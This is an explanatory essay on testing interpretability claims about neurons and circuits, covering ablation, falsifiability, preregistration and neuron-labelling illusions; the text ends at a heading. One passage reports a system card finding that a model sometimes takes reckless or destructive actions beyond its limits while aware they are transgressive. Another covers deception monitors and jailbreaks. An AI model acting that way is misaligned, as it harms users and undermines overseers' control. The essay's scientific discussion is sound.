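# Scepticism and truth-seeking in interpretability: how to test claims about neurons and circuits

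## What a claim about a neuron or circuit says

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the numbers inside a trained neural network produce its outputs. Engineers choose the network's architecture and training procedure, but its method for doing a task comes from training, which adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights. Nothing documents that method, so researchers have to work it out from the trained network, much as a programmer might reconstruct a program from its compiled file. They often state their results as short claims about parts, such as "this neuron detects dates" or "that group of components picks a later year". Such a claim can mean several things, some much stronger than others, and the evidence it needs depends on which one the researcher means.

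### From text to prediction

Most language models are transformers, a type of network that takes in a text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is often studied because it is very small by today's standards. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) tested it on sentences that break off in the middle of a year, such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and measured the probabilities it gave for the next two digits. Across 10,000 sentences, the total probability of years after the start year was on average 81.7 percentage points higher than that of all other years.

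GPT-2 small first turns each token into a list of 768 numbers. That list is the starting state of the token's residual stream, a running total to which every later layer adds. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as reading from the stream, computing something and adding the result back in. The model has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads and a feed-forward block, or MLP. The attention heads move information from one token's stream to another's. In the example, heads at the final "17" copy information from the "32" earlier in the sentence. The MLP, which contains the neurons, then works on each token's stream separately.

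A neuron does one small calculation. It has a list of input weights, w_in, and a list of output weights, w_out, each as long as the residual stream x. It multiplies x by w_in entry by entry, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve g, which flattens most negative values to nearly zero. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation:

n = g(x · w_in)

The neuron then adds n × w_out to the stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "neuron" only for values that have passed through such a curve. This restriction makes sense because the curve acts on each neuron separately, so a single neuron might mean something by itself. In the residual stream, one could rotate all the coordinates and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's output, so no single coordinate there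 has any special standing.

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Apart from a rescaling step, the logits are a sum of contributions from the heads and neurons, so we can measure how much a given neuron directly contributed to the answer "33". Its indirect effects, through later layers, are harder to trace.

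### Features, probes and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that a researcher claims the network represents, such as "this token belongs to a date". This definition is loose. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three versions of it in *Toy Models of Superposition* and did not firmly commit to any. In practice, researchers look for features as directions. A layer's activations can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. If dates raise neuron 5 by two units for every unit they raise neuron 90, the date direction combines the two neurons in that ratio, and the point's distance along it measures how strongly the feature is present. A single neuron corresponds to a direction along one axis.

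Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things, such as dates, football scores and chemical formulas. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, which causes some interference when two of them occur together. Elhage, Hume and colleagues produced the effect in toy networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important and dropped the rest. When they were rare, it began to represent the others too, at overlapping angles. Researchers still dispute how well this describes large language models.

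Researchers have tools that read activations and tools that change them. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a property from the activations. For example, researchers can train one on a layer's activations for thousands of labelled sentences and see whether it learns to tell those with a date from those without. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. One dictionary entry may be active on dates and little else, even where no neuron is that selective.

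Ablation replaces a component's activation with zero, an average or a value from another input. For example, one might set a neuron to zero and see whether the model gets worse at completing dates. Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of copying activations from "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is" to see which ones move the answer from "Paris" towards "Rome".

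A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular task. Hanna and colleagues found one for the year sentences by feeding chosen components a version of the sentence in which the start year ended in 01. Their circuit consists of a few attention heads, which bring the start year to the end of the sentence, and the last four MLP blocks, which raise the logits of later years. When they fed the 01 sentence to everything outside the circuit, the model kept 89.5% of its original score.

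### Five claims about one neuron

Suppose a researcher finds a neuron in the sixth layer of a small language model. The twenty excerpts that activate it most strongly, out of a large collection of text, contain dates, such as "4 July 1776", "on 12 March" and "between May and June 1940". She writes "date neuron" in her notes. What has she found?

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that researchers studying brains and neural networks have tended to conflate questions that need separate evidence: whether information is present, whether the system uses it, what a component does with it, and how the components' jobs fit together. Applying these distinctions to this neuron gives five claims, each requiring stronger evidence than the last.

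The most modest claim is that the neuron fires on dates. This is a claim about correlation, and to check it the researcher needs a fair sample of text, with and without dates, across the whole range of activations. The twenty excerpts with the highest activations are not enough, because they would miss football scores if the neuron also fired on those a little less strongly.

The claim that a neuron's activation can be used to identify dates goes further than the claim that the neuron fires on dates, because it requires inferring the text from the activation. If a neuron fires on 90% of date tokens and 5% of all others, and 1% of tokens belong to dates, then in 10,000 tokens it fires on 90 date tokens and 495 others. Fewer than one in six firings marks a date, so the neuron is a poor date detector even though it fires on most date tokens. Testing the further claim requires choosing a threshold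 or training a probe on some texts, then counting hits and false alarms on held-out texts.

So far nothing shows that the model uses the information. Hu and colleagues cite a finding from human vision that researchers can decode the category of a seen object from large parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people go on to categorise it. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain that something earlier in the network might drive both the activation and the output, in which case the activation would predict the output without contributing to it. In their notation, decoding compares p(y | h), the probability of an output y given the activation h, with p(y). To show that the model uses the information, researchers need p(y | do(h := h′)), the probability of y once an experimenter has set the activation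 to h′. For the date neuron, the experimenter would set the activation to its value on dateless text and check whether the model's predictions after "4 July" change.

If ablating the neuron worsens predictions in passages full of dates, the neuron matters, but its job is still unknown. It might raise the logits of number tokens after the name of a month. It might instead mark the text as history writing, which makes words like "treaty" more likely. Either job would explain the result. To claim a specified job, the researcher has to state it and work out where the rival explanations predict different results. If the neuron's job is to raise numbers after months, ablation should lower the logits of numbers after "March" even in a dentist's appointment reminder, and should leave the logit of "treaty" unchanged.

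Silencing a brain area can disrupt a behaviour that the animal can still perform without that area, so a real effect can mislead researchers about what the area does. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) shows this in zebra finches. The study tested Nif, a brain area that sends signals to HVC, another area that is essential to song. When the researchers temporarily silenced Nif with a drug in five birds, the birds typically sang within twenty minutes, but their songs had collapsed into something like the babble of juveniles. On its own, this result would suggest that Nif helps to produce the song. But when the researchers permanently destroyed Nif, also in five birds, the birds resumed singing two days after surgery with songs much like their old ones, without having practised in between. Recordings from HVC showed that the sudden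 loss of input from Nif had disrupted HVC's normal activity, and that HVC recovered over the following days.

Bence Ölveczky, whose laboratory did the work, said in Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* that "there is a danger to overinterpreting." The parallel with language models is loose, since a model does not heal between runs. But later components can partly make up for an ablated attention head within a single run, and Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which the amount of this self-repair varied from input to input. An ablation therefore measures the component together with the rest of the network's response to losing it.

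The strongest of the five claims is about how the neuron's job fits into the whole mechanism. For example, certain heads might carry the month's name to the neuron, and a later MLP block might turn the neuron's signal into higher logits for numbers. Evidence for such a claim comes from a series of interventions on particular inputs, outputs and paths, with measurements of the quantities in between. The greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small has this kind of support. Hanna and colleagues patched separate routes through the network, which let them distinguish a block's direct contribution from its contribution through later blocks. Their claim is about heads and whole MLP blocks, which are far coarser units than a single neuron.

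Hu and colleagues intend researchers to return to these questions, because the answer to a later one can make them reconsider whether a single neuron was the right thing to study. They note that in the prefrontal cortex, experimenters can still decode information about a task from the population of cells after excluding those that individually respond to it. If the same held for dates, a neuron accurately labelled a "date neuron" would be only a minor part of how the network represents them.

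### Why people over-read

Papers often word their findings more strongly than their evidence supports. Joshi and colleagues compared wording with method in 50 interpretability papers and found that 53.5% of 185 claims could be read as making a stronger causal claim than the method could support. A typical case was a patching result reported with the verb "encodes" or as "the circuit" for a task. In 12.4% of the claims the gap was even wider, for example where a probe had shown only that information was decodable. The 53.5% figure is uncertain because a language model did the main coding, and it drops to 47% if certain stock phrases are not counted as overclaims. Joshi and colleagues also stress that it measures wording, not whether the findings are wrong. Many researchers write "encodes" when they mean "is decodable from". Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose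 Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined ten papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims.

Loose vocabulary explains only part of this. Searching through many neurons also turns up impressive examples by chance. GPT-2 small has about 37,000 neurons, and if one in a thousand would show a run of dates in its top excerpts by luck, a search through all of them would find about 37 "date neurons". SAEs can add many more candidates, and Sharkey and colleagues mention one for GPT-4 with 16 million dictionary entries. Authors naturally print the cleanest examples. Sharkey and colleagues add that papers rarely describe the rounds of guessing and testing that came before the final explanation, and that researchers have picked tasks because they are easy to study, which makes the methods look better than they are.

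People also readily find a theme in twenty excerpts. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which even arbitrarily chosen directions in a network's activation space yielded plausible explanations. The themes that come to mind are human ones, and a network may work quite differently. A small transformer trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) used a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. Someone who expected the network to carry digits might have wrongly concluded that it did.

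Nothing automatically corrects such mistakes. An engineer can check an image classifier against labelled photographs, but nobody has a list of the features that GPT-2 really uses. Elhage, Hume and colleagues had to invent synthetic features for their toy networks for this reason. Researchers can build small networks whose workings they know and test their methods on them, but success there does not guarantee success on a model that nobody designed by hand. A wrong label on a neuron can stay in the literature for years without causing any visible failure. Sharkey and colleagues, several of them leading researchers in the field, say that confusing hypotheses with conclusions is "regrettably" common.

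### Scepticism as a working habit, and what rides on it

A sceptical researcher routinely treats "date neuron" as a guess, asks what else could have produced the same twenty excerpts, and runs an experiment that can distinguish between the explanations. She also questions negative results, since an ablation with no effect may only mean that other components compensated for the missing one. Her motive is truth-seeking, a term the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda uses in his advice to newcomers. She wants to know whether the claim is true, even if the answer undermines the paper.

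These claims matter more now that developers use such findings to judge their models. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report on capabilities and safety that accompanies the model, Anthropic describes experiments with SAE features and other interpretability methods as practical tools in its alignment assessment. The card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5, reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate "it is aware that these actions are transgressive". "Aware" could cover more than one of the five claims. It might mean that researchers can read a representation of wrongdoing from the activations while the model acts, or that this representation affects what the model does next. We would expect changing the representation to change the behaviour only on the second reading.

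Weak claims can be useful. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a monitor based only on correlation might be unable to distinguish a model that recognises deception from one that is practising it, but could still be worth having because it would flag both for a human to look at. Treating the absence of a flag as a sign of honesty, however, requires that the model be unable to deceive without triggering the monitor, even on inputs the testers never tried. Joshi and colleagues describe the same limit for refusal, a model's declining of harmful requests. An experiment may show that changing certain activations makes a model refuse under the conditions tested, but this does not justify expecting the same result against a new jailbreak, a prompt written to get round the model's safeguards.

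## Writing the claim down so that it can fail

The note "date neuron" does not commit the researcher to any particular result, so no experiment can show that it is wrong. She first replaces it with a claim that could fail, and writes down what the claim rules out and which other explanations would fit the same twenty excerpts. Then, before running anything, she chooses the test, the data and the result that will count as failure. If she made these choices after seeing the result, she could easily make them in her own favour.

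### What the claim rules out

A claim is falsifiable if some possible result would show it to be false. In interpretability, the demand for such claims goes back to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), which draws on the philosopher Karl Popper. Leavitt and Morcos thought the field relied too heavily on appealing pictures and examples. They advised researchers to be more sceptical of a result the more intuitive it feels.

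To show the remedy, they rewrite one hypothesis three times. The first version is that feature-selective neurons, which respond mainly to one kind of input, are the "foundation" of a network's function. Nobody can test this, because nobody knows what a network without that foundation would look like. The second version predicts that if selectivity matters, selective neurons should exist. That prediction could fail, but some selective neurons may arise by chance, and a network could contain them without needing them. The third predicts that ablating selective neurons will lower the network's accuracy. The fourth predicts more exactly that ablating neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to each neuron's selectivity. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network relies on directions spread across many neurons, in which case ablating such a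 direction should do more damage than ablating single neurons.

Researchers had already run experiments of the third kind. In one that Leavitt and Morcos cite, neurons selective for a class were no more important to the network than unselective ones. In another, on language tasks, ablating neurons selective for linguistic features did more damage than ablating less selective ones. Someone defending the word "foundation" could have accepted both results without changing their position.

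The claim that the date neuron raises the logits of number tokens after a month, in any kind of text, is already specific enough to fail. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) gives its AI agents a useful template for such claims. A hypothesis must specify what the component computes, which tokens it works on and what it contributes downstream. If a test refutes the hypothesis, the agent must explain why it failed and use that explanation to constrain the next hypothesis.

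### A neuron for "doctor" or for "male"

Even a precise claim can pass a test that a rival claim would also have passed. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) adopt Leavitt and Morcos's demand that interpretations be falsifiable and add two more. An interpretation should also be reproducible, so that it holds across repeated runs and on unfamiliar inputs, and predictive, so that we can use it to predict how the model will behave in conditions nobody has tried. They rate four families of methods, including SAEs and probes, by judgement rather than measurement, and find that none meets all three standards.

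Their example is a model that translates English into Spanish. Given "The doctor lost a stethoscope", it writes "El doctor", with the masculine article. The translation is valid because Spanish requires a gender here, but the model may have chosen the masculine because of the profession. Suppose that every doctor in the training data is male and every male person is a doctor, and that researchers find a neuron whose activation makes the model write "el". The neuron could detect either doctors or men. If it detects doctors, the model is inferring gender from profession, a bias someone might want to remove. If it detects men, removing the neuron would destroy information the model needs.

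To tell the readings apart, we need a sentence in which the profession and the gender do not occur together. More sentences like those in the training data would not help, because the two properties always occur together there. The stethoscope sentence would not help either, since the model might already have represented the person as a man. The table below adds a more mundane possibility, that the neuron promotes the word "el" before any masculine noun. In the table, we also assume that the model translates every sentence correctly.

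| Sentence to translate | Neuron detects doctors | Neuron detects men | Neuron promotes "el" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor finished his shift | fires | fires | fires |
| The doctor finished her shift | fires | silent | silent |
| The nurse finished his shift | silent | fires | fires |
| The book fell | silent | silent | fires |

The female doctor and the male nurse separate the two original readings, but only the book ("el libro") separates "detects men" from "promotes el". The results may also match none of the columns. A neuron that fires for both the female doctor and the male nurse, but not for the book, might respond to anyone who is a doctor or a man. One that fires for neither person might fire only for male doctors. Lee and colleagues make the general point that both of their readings can be reproducible, and that we can tell which one justifies an intervention only from their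 differing predictions outside the training distribution.

### When to be sceptical

Researchers often leave out the dull explanation. Nanda (2025), in *My Research Process*, writes that he often dismisses a paper because he can see a "simple and boring explanation" for the observations that the authors did not test. He estimates that at least half of papers are basically useless because their authors were not sceptical enough. This is an experienced supervisor's impression and isn't based on a count, but it suggests looking first for an untested simple explanation when reading a paper.

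Nanda recommends different kinds of doubt at different stages of a project. A companion post, *How I Think About My Research Process*, divides the work after choosing a problem into exploration, understanding and distillation. Exploration is for gathering information, and studying a single prompt closely is fine. The danger is becoming attached to one or two ideas and missing what is going on. Believing something false for a while does little harm, provided the researcher keeps trying to disprove it. Nanda thinks junior researchers often get stuck at this stage because they feel they should already have a hypothesis.

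He also warns against too much doubt at this stage. To design a good experiment, he tries to imagine a world in which the hypothesis is true and works out what else would follow. A researcher who won't take the "date neuron" hypothesis seriously until she has proof won't ask what it implies for text such as a dentist's appointment reminder.

The understanding stage begins once a researcher has hypotheses that she can write down and test. She then has to be exact about what each experiment shows and rely more on numbers. Nanda advises drawing any individual examples at random, because people pick ones that favour their hypothesis without noticing. The exception is a claim that something exists, which one good example is enough to support.

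Distillation means reducing the work to a few claims and making the case for them to a sceptical outsider. Researchers can be tempted to choose the story that looks best, which can mean overstating results or leaving out limitations and negative findings. Nanda recommends spending a lot of time at this stage looking for explanations the project has missed, and returning to an earlier stage if one turns up. He says all this comes from personal experience and may not suit everyone.

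### How much a result should count

During the understanding stage, Nanda finds it useful to ask whether an observation was more likely under one hypothesis or another. Bayes' rule turns that question into arithmetic. For the translation neuron, it gives:

odds after = odds before × P(result if "doctor") ÷ P(result if "male")

Suppose a researcher starts with even odds between the "doctor" and "male" readings. She tries a sentence about a male doctor, and the neuron fires. This result had a probability of 0.9 under both readings, so the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1 and the odds don't change. A hundred more such sentences wouldn't change them either. Then she tries a sentence about a female doctor, and the neuron fires again. This result had a probability of 0.9 under the "doctor" reading but only 0.1 under the "male" reading. The odds are now nine to one in favour of "doctor", which means a 90%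 probability if there are no other possibilities.

Usually there are. Nanda says that most of the probability should normally be on "something I haven't thought of yet". Suppose she gives "doctor" and "male" 25% each and leaves 50% for everything else. She cannot work out what an unknown explanation predicts, so for a yes-or-no result she guesses 0.5. After the female doctor, the three weights are:

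- "doctor": 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225
- "male": 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025
- something else: 0.50 × 0.5 = 0.250

Dividing each by their sum, 0.5, gives 45%, 5% and 50%. "Doctor" is still nine times as probable as "male", but it is more likely to be wrong than right, so beating one rival is not enough to establish a claim.

A riskier prediction would help more. Suppose the "doctor" reading had implied that ablating the neuron would lower the logit of "el" by between 1.0 and 1.2, again with a probability of 0.9, and that the result fell in that range. Under an unknown explanation, the result would rarely fall there by luck. If we give it a probability of 0.1 under both that explanation and the "male" reading, the probability of "doctor" rises from 25% to 75%. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) recommends "severe tests" for much the same reason,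 and has researchers ask how likely their method is to show that a mechanism is absent when it really is. Nanda considers explicit numbers overkill most of the time, and the ones here are invented, but even rough guesses would have shown the researcher that her first hundred sentences were a waste of time.

### When a prediction fails

Suppose the researcher ablates the date neuron and the number logits do not change. She can still defend her claim by saying that other components compensated, that she ablated the neuron in the wrong way, or that her sentences were unusual. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem. An experiment tests a hypothesis together with every assumption behind the experiment, so a failure never shows which of them was wrong. Writing down what a claim rules out is useless if she can always blame one of the assumptions instead.

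A researcher can test her assumptions separately, for example by using a positive control, a case in which the effect is known to be present, so a working method should find it. If the method finds the effect there and the prediction still fails, she can no longer blame the method. If the method misses it, her result is not evidence for or against the claim.

*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a control that prevented a false conclusion. The project asked whether a model's direction for refusing requests lay within the part of its activation space that represents moral content. The test measured how much of a direction lay there, and a low score for refusal would have seemed to show clearly that it did not. As a control, the project scored moral directions that it had left out when defining that space. At the token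 just before the reply in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, they scored between 0.40 and 0.47, while the 95th percentile for random directions was 0.557. The test could not identify even moral directions at that token, so a low score there would not have shown that the refusal direction lay outside the moral space.

In another experiment, on a Llama model, patching in the content of a different request changed refusals erratically. The patch itself was working, because it moved the model's moral judgements consistently. The model was already refusing 83–100% of the requests in question, which left refusals little room to rise. With this evidence, Reblitz-Richardson could trace the failure to one assumption.

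A positive control can also fail to produce its intended effect. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested SAE features in small Pythia models. Its positive control removed a direction tied to a concept word's logit, which should hurt predictions of that word more than other predictions. At layer 8 of the 160-million-parameter model, the test detected this effect for all 110 features. At layer 8 of the 410-million-parameter model, it detected the effect for 7%, but in 93% of cases there, the removal had hurt predictions of the concept word less than other predictions. The intended effect was mostly missing, so the low detection rate can't be used to judge the test.

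It also helps to decide in advance when a result will not count. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, studied how small language models learn, and sometimes lose, the rule that "she" follows a girl's name. They edited the training data to weaken the rule by three different amounts. Under their plan, a result was "unscoreable", rather than a pass or a fail, if the edit damaged unrelated abilities. The middle-strength edit caused such damage in two of three training runs. Li and Sreedhar threw out its result even though it matched their prediction, which makes their exclusion rule easier to believe.

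*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) applies similar discipline to the data used to test whether a model, when explaining an answer, draws on the computation that produced it. The paper uses one set of questions to develop each measurement, a second to settle remaining choices such as the layer, and a third for the test itself. Each test set gets one analysis, so anyone with a better idea after a failure needs fresh data to test it. A failure means only that this test did not establish the claim, because the model might draw on the computation in a way that the test did not cover.

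### Preregistration in interpretability

The formal version of this is preregistration, a practice that comes from clinical trials. As *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) describes it, researchers record their hypotheses, design and planned analysis on a public, time-stamped platform before they begin, and later report any departures from the plan. In *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021), van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer found that preregistration was increasingly common in medicine and psychology but rarely discussed in natural language processing.

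Some interpretability researchers now write down their predictions before testing them. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied a mistake in which a language model writes one wrong plus or minus sign in a long calculation and then carries on correctly. They used 1,000 solutions to find the layers that write the sign in five models. Then they saved their predictions and numerical pass marks in a version-control repository and tested them on 2,253 new solutions. Of 29 predictions, 23 passed. For Phi-4, they predicted that their intervention would fail, changing the sign in at most 10% of cases, and it changed 6 of 145. For Gemma, the layers they had picked turned out not to be the best, but they still scored the predictions at those layers and reported four near misses.

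This is much better evidence than testing a circuit on the same examples used to choose it, but 23 out of 29 is not a simple success rate. Agarwal and colleagues wrote the plans one model at a time and used what they learned from earlier models to set later pass marks. They added one of the 23 successes after fixing the plan, and labelled it exploratory. Some pass marks were easy to reach, such as a layer's average contribution being above zero. Because Agarwal and colleagues control the repository, its dates are weaker evidence than an entry in an outside registry.

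A pass mark can even be one that no result could miss. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set four numerical marks for an explanation of a tiny transformer, then acknowledged that three of them tested nothing when applied to the network the explanation came from. McCann had built the explanation from that network's weights, so comparing the two sets of weights was bound to give a difference of zero. Two other marks compared predicted effects with measured ones, but the prediction method was mathematically guaranteed to match the measurement. The fourth mark tested behaviour, and the explanation missed it, with an error 1.74 times the limit. Anyone setting a pass mark should first describe a result that would miss it.

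A prediction can also include the researcher's confidence. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) attached a probability to each of fourteen predictions, of which seven held, four failed and three split. With enough such predictions, readers can check whether those made with 80% confidence come true about 80% of the time.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that preregistration is more necessary when experiments are quick and cheap to run. Researchers can try only a few variations if each run is slow and expensive, but someone who can run fifty ablations in an afternoon has fifty chances to pass by luck. A preregistered plan still allows exploration, as long as researchers label it. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), a study of automated scores for explanations of SAE features, Chen reports that the scores were higher on one kind of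 text excerpt for 44 of 49 features, and labels this an after-the-fact finding. Chen had preregistered a test of whether the excerpts also changed the features' ranking, and it did not show that they did.

For the date neuron, the researcher could write her plan on one dated page. In 200 appointment reminders and 200 history passages, all from documents she has not yet looked at, she will replace the neuron's activation with its average value. Her claim passes if the logits of number tokens after a month fall by at least 0.3 on average in both sets. If the effect varies from text to text with a standard deviation of about 1, the average over 200 texts has a standard error of 1 ÷ √200, or about 0.07, so noise alone is unlikely to produce a drop of 0.3. As a control, she will also replace each month with a weekday, which should lower the number logits considerably. If it doesn't, something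 is wrong with her texts or her score, and she will discard the result. She also writes down that if other components make up for the missing neuron, she will conclude that the model can predict these numbers without it.

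## Testing what a neuron is said to respond to

The ablation plan tests whether the date neuron affects the model's output, but not the more modest claim that the neuron fires on dates. The researcher's only evidence for that claim is still the twenty excerpts at the top of her list.

Most people start by running a large collection of text through the model, recording the neuron's activation on every token, sorting the texts by their highest activation and reading the first ten or twenty. Sharkey and colleagues call this the simplest way to find out what activates a component, and it is still common. For example, *ScopeSAE* (2026) rates SAE features by giving their top-activating contexts to a language model, which describes each feature and scores it.

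### An illusion in BERT

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how badly these lists can mislead. BERT is a language model that reads a whole sentence at once, and the study summarised each sentence with 768 numbers from its last layer. The paper calls each number a neuron, but these are coordinates of the layer's output, not MLP neurons, so there was less reason to expect each one to mean something by itself.

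Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 activated most strongly on those about the meaning of songs, such as Johnny Cash's "King of the Hill". In Wikipedia passages, it activated most strongly on sentences that began with dates, such as "On 20 August 2010". In novels, the top sentences described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. A researcher who had only the Wikipedia passages could easily have labelled 221 a date neuron.

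To find out how common this was, they used four datasets: 164,246 Quora questions, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 other sentences from Wikipedia and 198,085 sentences from online novels. They picked neurons at random and took the ten sentences that activated each one most. For comparison, they did the same for random directions in the 768-dimensional space and drew sets of ten sentences at random. Two annotators then looked in each set for a pattern shared by at least three of the ten sentences, which could be a topic, a recurring phrase or a similar length. The annotators knew which dataset a set came from, but not whether it was a top-ten list or a random draw.

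| Source of the ten sentences | Number judged | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random draw | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The annotators found far fewer patterns in the random draws than in the top sentences, so the top sentences did have something in common. But the pattern depended on the dataset, and a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four datasets. Random directions also produced patterns as often as neurons did, so finding a pattern was not evidence that a neuron had a special role.

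Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion to three causes, one of which is that each dataset covers only a small part of English. A simple classifier could tell from BERT's 768 numbers which dataset most sentences came from, so the datasets occupy different regions of the space. The sentences furthest along a given direction therefore come from a different region in each dataset.

That explains why the patterns change, but not why they exist. The study's proposed explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together. The far end of almost any direction is likely to fall near some cluster, perhaps of sentences about war or mathematics, and the top ten sentences will then share that cluster's topic even if the direction has nothing to do with it. In line with this, the top ten sentences resembled one another's close neighbours more in lists with a pattern (an average of 0.026,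 where 1 would be a perfect match) than in lists without one (0.010). This is evidence of a difference between the lists, but not of a close match in either.

The last cause is the annotators. One of the six found an average of 0.56 patterns per list, and another found 1.6. The most unusual 1% of Quora questions filled 48% of the places in the top-ten lists, so Bolukbasi and colleagues also checked whether these questions were responsible for the illusion. The illusion remained when they left them out.

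They did find some meanings that held up when they looked at the whole range of activations. They sorted the sentences into five bands by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common across the bands. Within a single dataset, this happened for 23–30% of word-neuron pairs, compared with 1.7% by chance. It happened in all four datasets for 1.9% of pairs, whereas chance would give less than one in ten million if the datasets were independent. But the words that most often did this were ones like "can", "is" and "that", which nobody would pick out as the theme of a top-ten list.

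### Choosing fairer examples

The main recommendation from the BERT study is to use several datasets. These should differ in ways that matter to the claim. For a date neuron, one could use news reports, novels, computer code and forum posts, since date formats and the other uses of numbers vary between them. If the label fits only the news reports, the claim should be limited to news reports.

Sampling from the whole range of activations also helps. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) found that a neuron's effect on a network's output was spread quite evenly across all inputs, so the strongest activations account for only a small part of that effect. The researcher could divide the date neuron's activations into five bands, draw twenty tokens at random from each, and add a hundred tokens on which the neuron was inactive. She also needs a sample of dates chosen without looking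 at the activations, because otherwise she may miss the dates on which the neuron fails to fire.

A claim about neurons in general also needs to be tested on a random sample of neurons. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested 767 randomly chosen units, the counterparts of neurons, in nine image models. They showed more than 1,900 crowd workers images that activated a unit very strongly or very weakly, then asked which of two further images activated it more. When the two images came from the extremes of the unit's activation range, workers were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy fell sharply with less extreme images, so testing only the extremes would have made people seem to understand these units much better than they did.

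The people judging the examples shouldn't know what the researcher hopes to find. To test a neuron said to respond to dates, a colleague could mix its excerpts with excerpts from other neurons and ask raters to describe any theme they notice, without mentioning dates. If the raters also answer "dates" for the other neurons, the collection of text may simply contain many dates.

### Scoring a description by prediction

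Reading excerpts by hand is too slow for hundreds of thousands of neurons, and it gives no clear measure of whether a label is right. In 2023, a team at OpenAI proposed using language models for both tasks. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, treated a written explanation as a set of predictions, so that a good explanation of a neuron should let someone who has never seen its activations guess what they are. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure, which used GPT-4 to study the much smaller GPT-2 XL:

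1. Run 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and find the twenty that activate the neuron most.
2. Show GPT-4 such texts with the neuron's activation on each token, and ask for a short explanation of what the neuron fires on.
3. Give the explanation, without the activations, to a second copy of GPT-4. This copy, the simulator, predicts the neuron's activation on every token of some other texts.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

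If a is the real activation on a token, s is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages, the score is

r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) ÷ √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²)

with the sums running over all the tokens. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activations, and 0 means that they are no help. Suppose the date neuron's activations on "met on 4 July" are 0, 0, 6 and 8. From the explanation "dates", the simulator might predict 0, 0, 10 and 10, which gives a score of 0.98. From "names of months", it might predict 0, 0, 0 and 10, which gives 0.73. Multiplying all the predictions by two would change neither score, because correlation measures the pattern of activations and not their size.

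Bills and colleagues also tried a more demanding score. They replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 XL was running and measured how much the model's predictions changed, compared with how much they changed when the activations were replaced with their average. This took a lot of compute, so they mostly relied on correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

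They produced explanations for all 307,200 neurons in the model. According to OpenAI's summary, the "vast majority" scored poorly, and over 1,000 scored at least 0.8. Atkinson and Feucht give an average score of 0.147 for the neurons in layer 10. Human explanations scored higher than GPT-4's but still poorly, and scores fell when the team studied larger models. A low score could mean that GPT-4 had explained the neuron badly, that the simulator had misapplied a good explanation, or that no short explanation exists because the neuron is polysemantic.

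OpenAI acknowledged that even a high-scoring explanation may fail on unfamiliar text, and that it describes which inputs go with a neuron's activity but not what effects the neuron has. A neuron that fires on full stops might cause the model to begin the next word with a capital letter, or it might track the number of sentences.

### What the high scores missed

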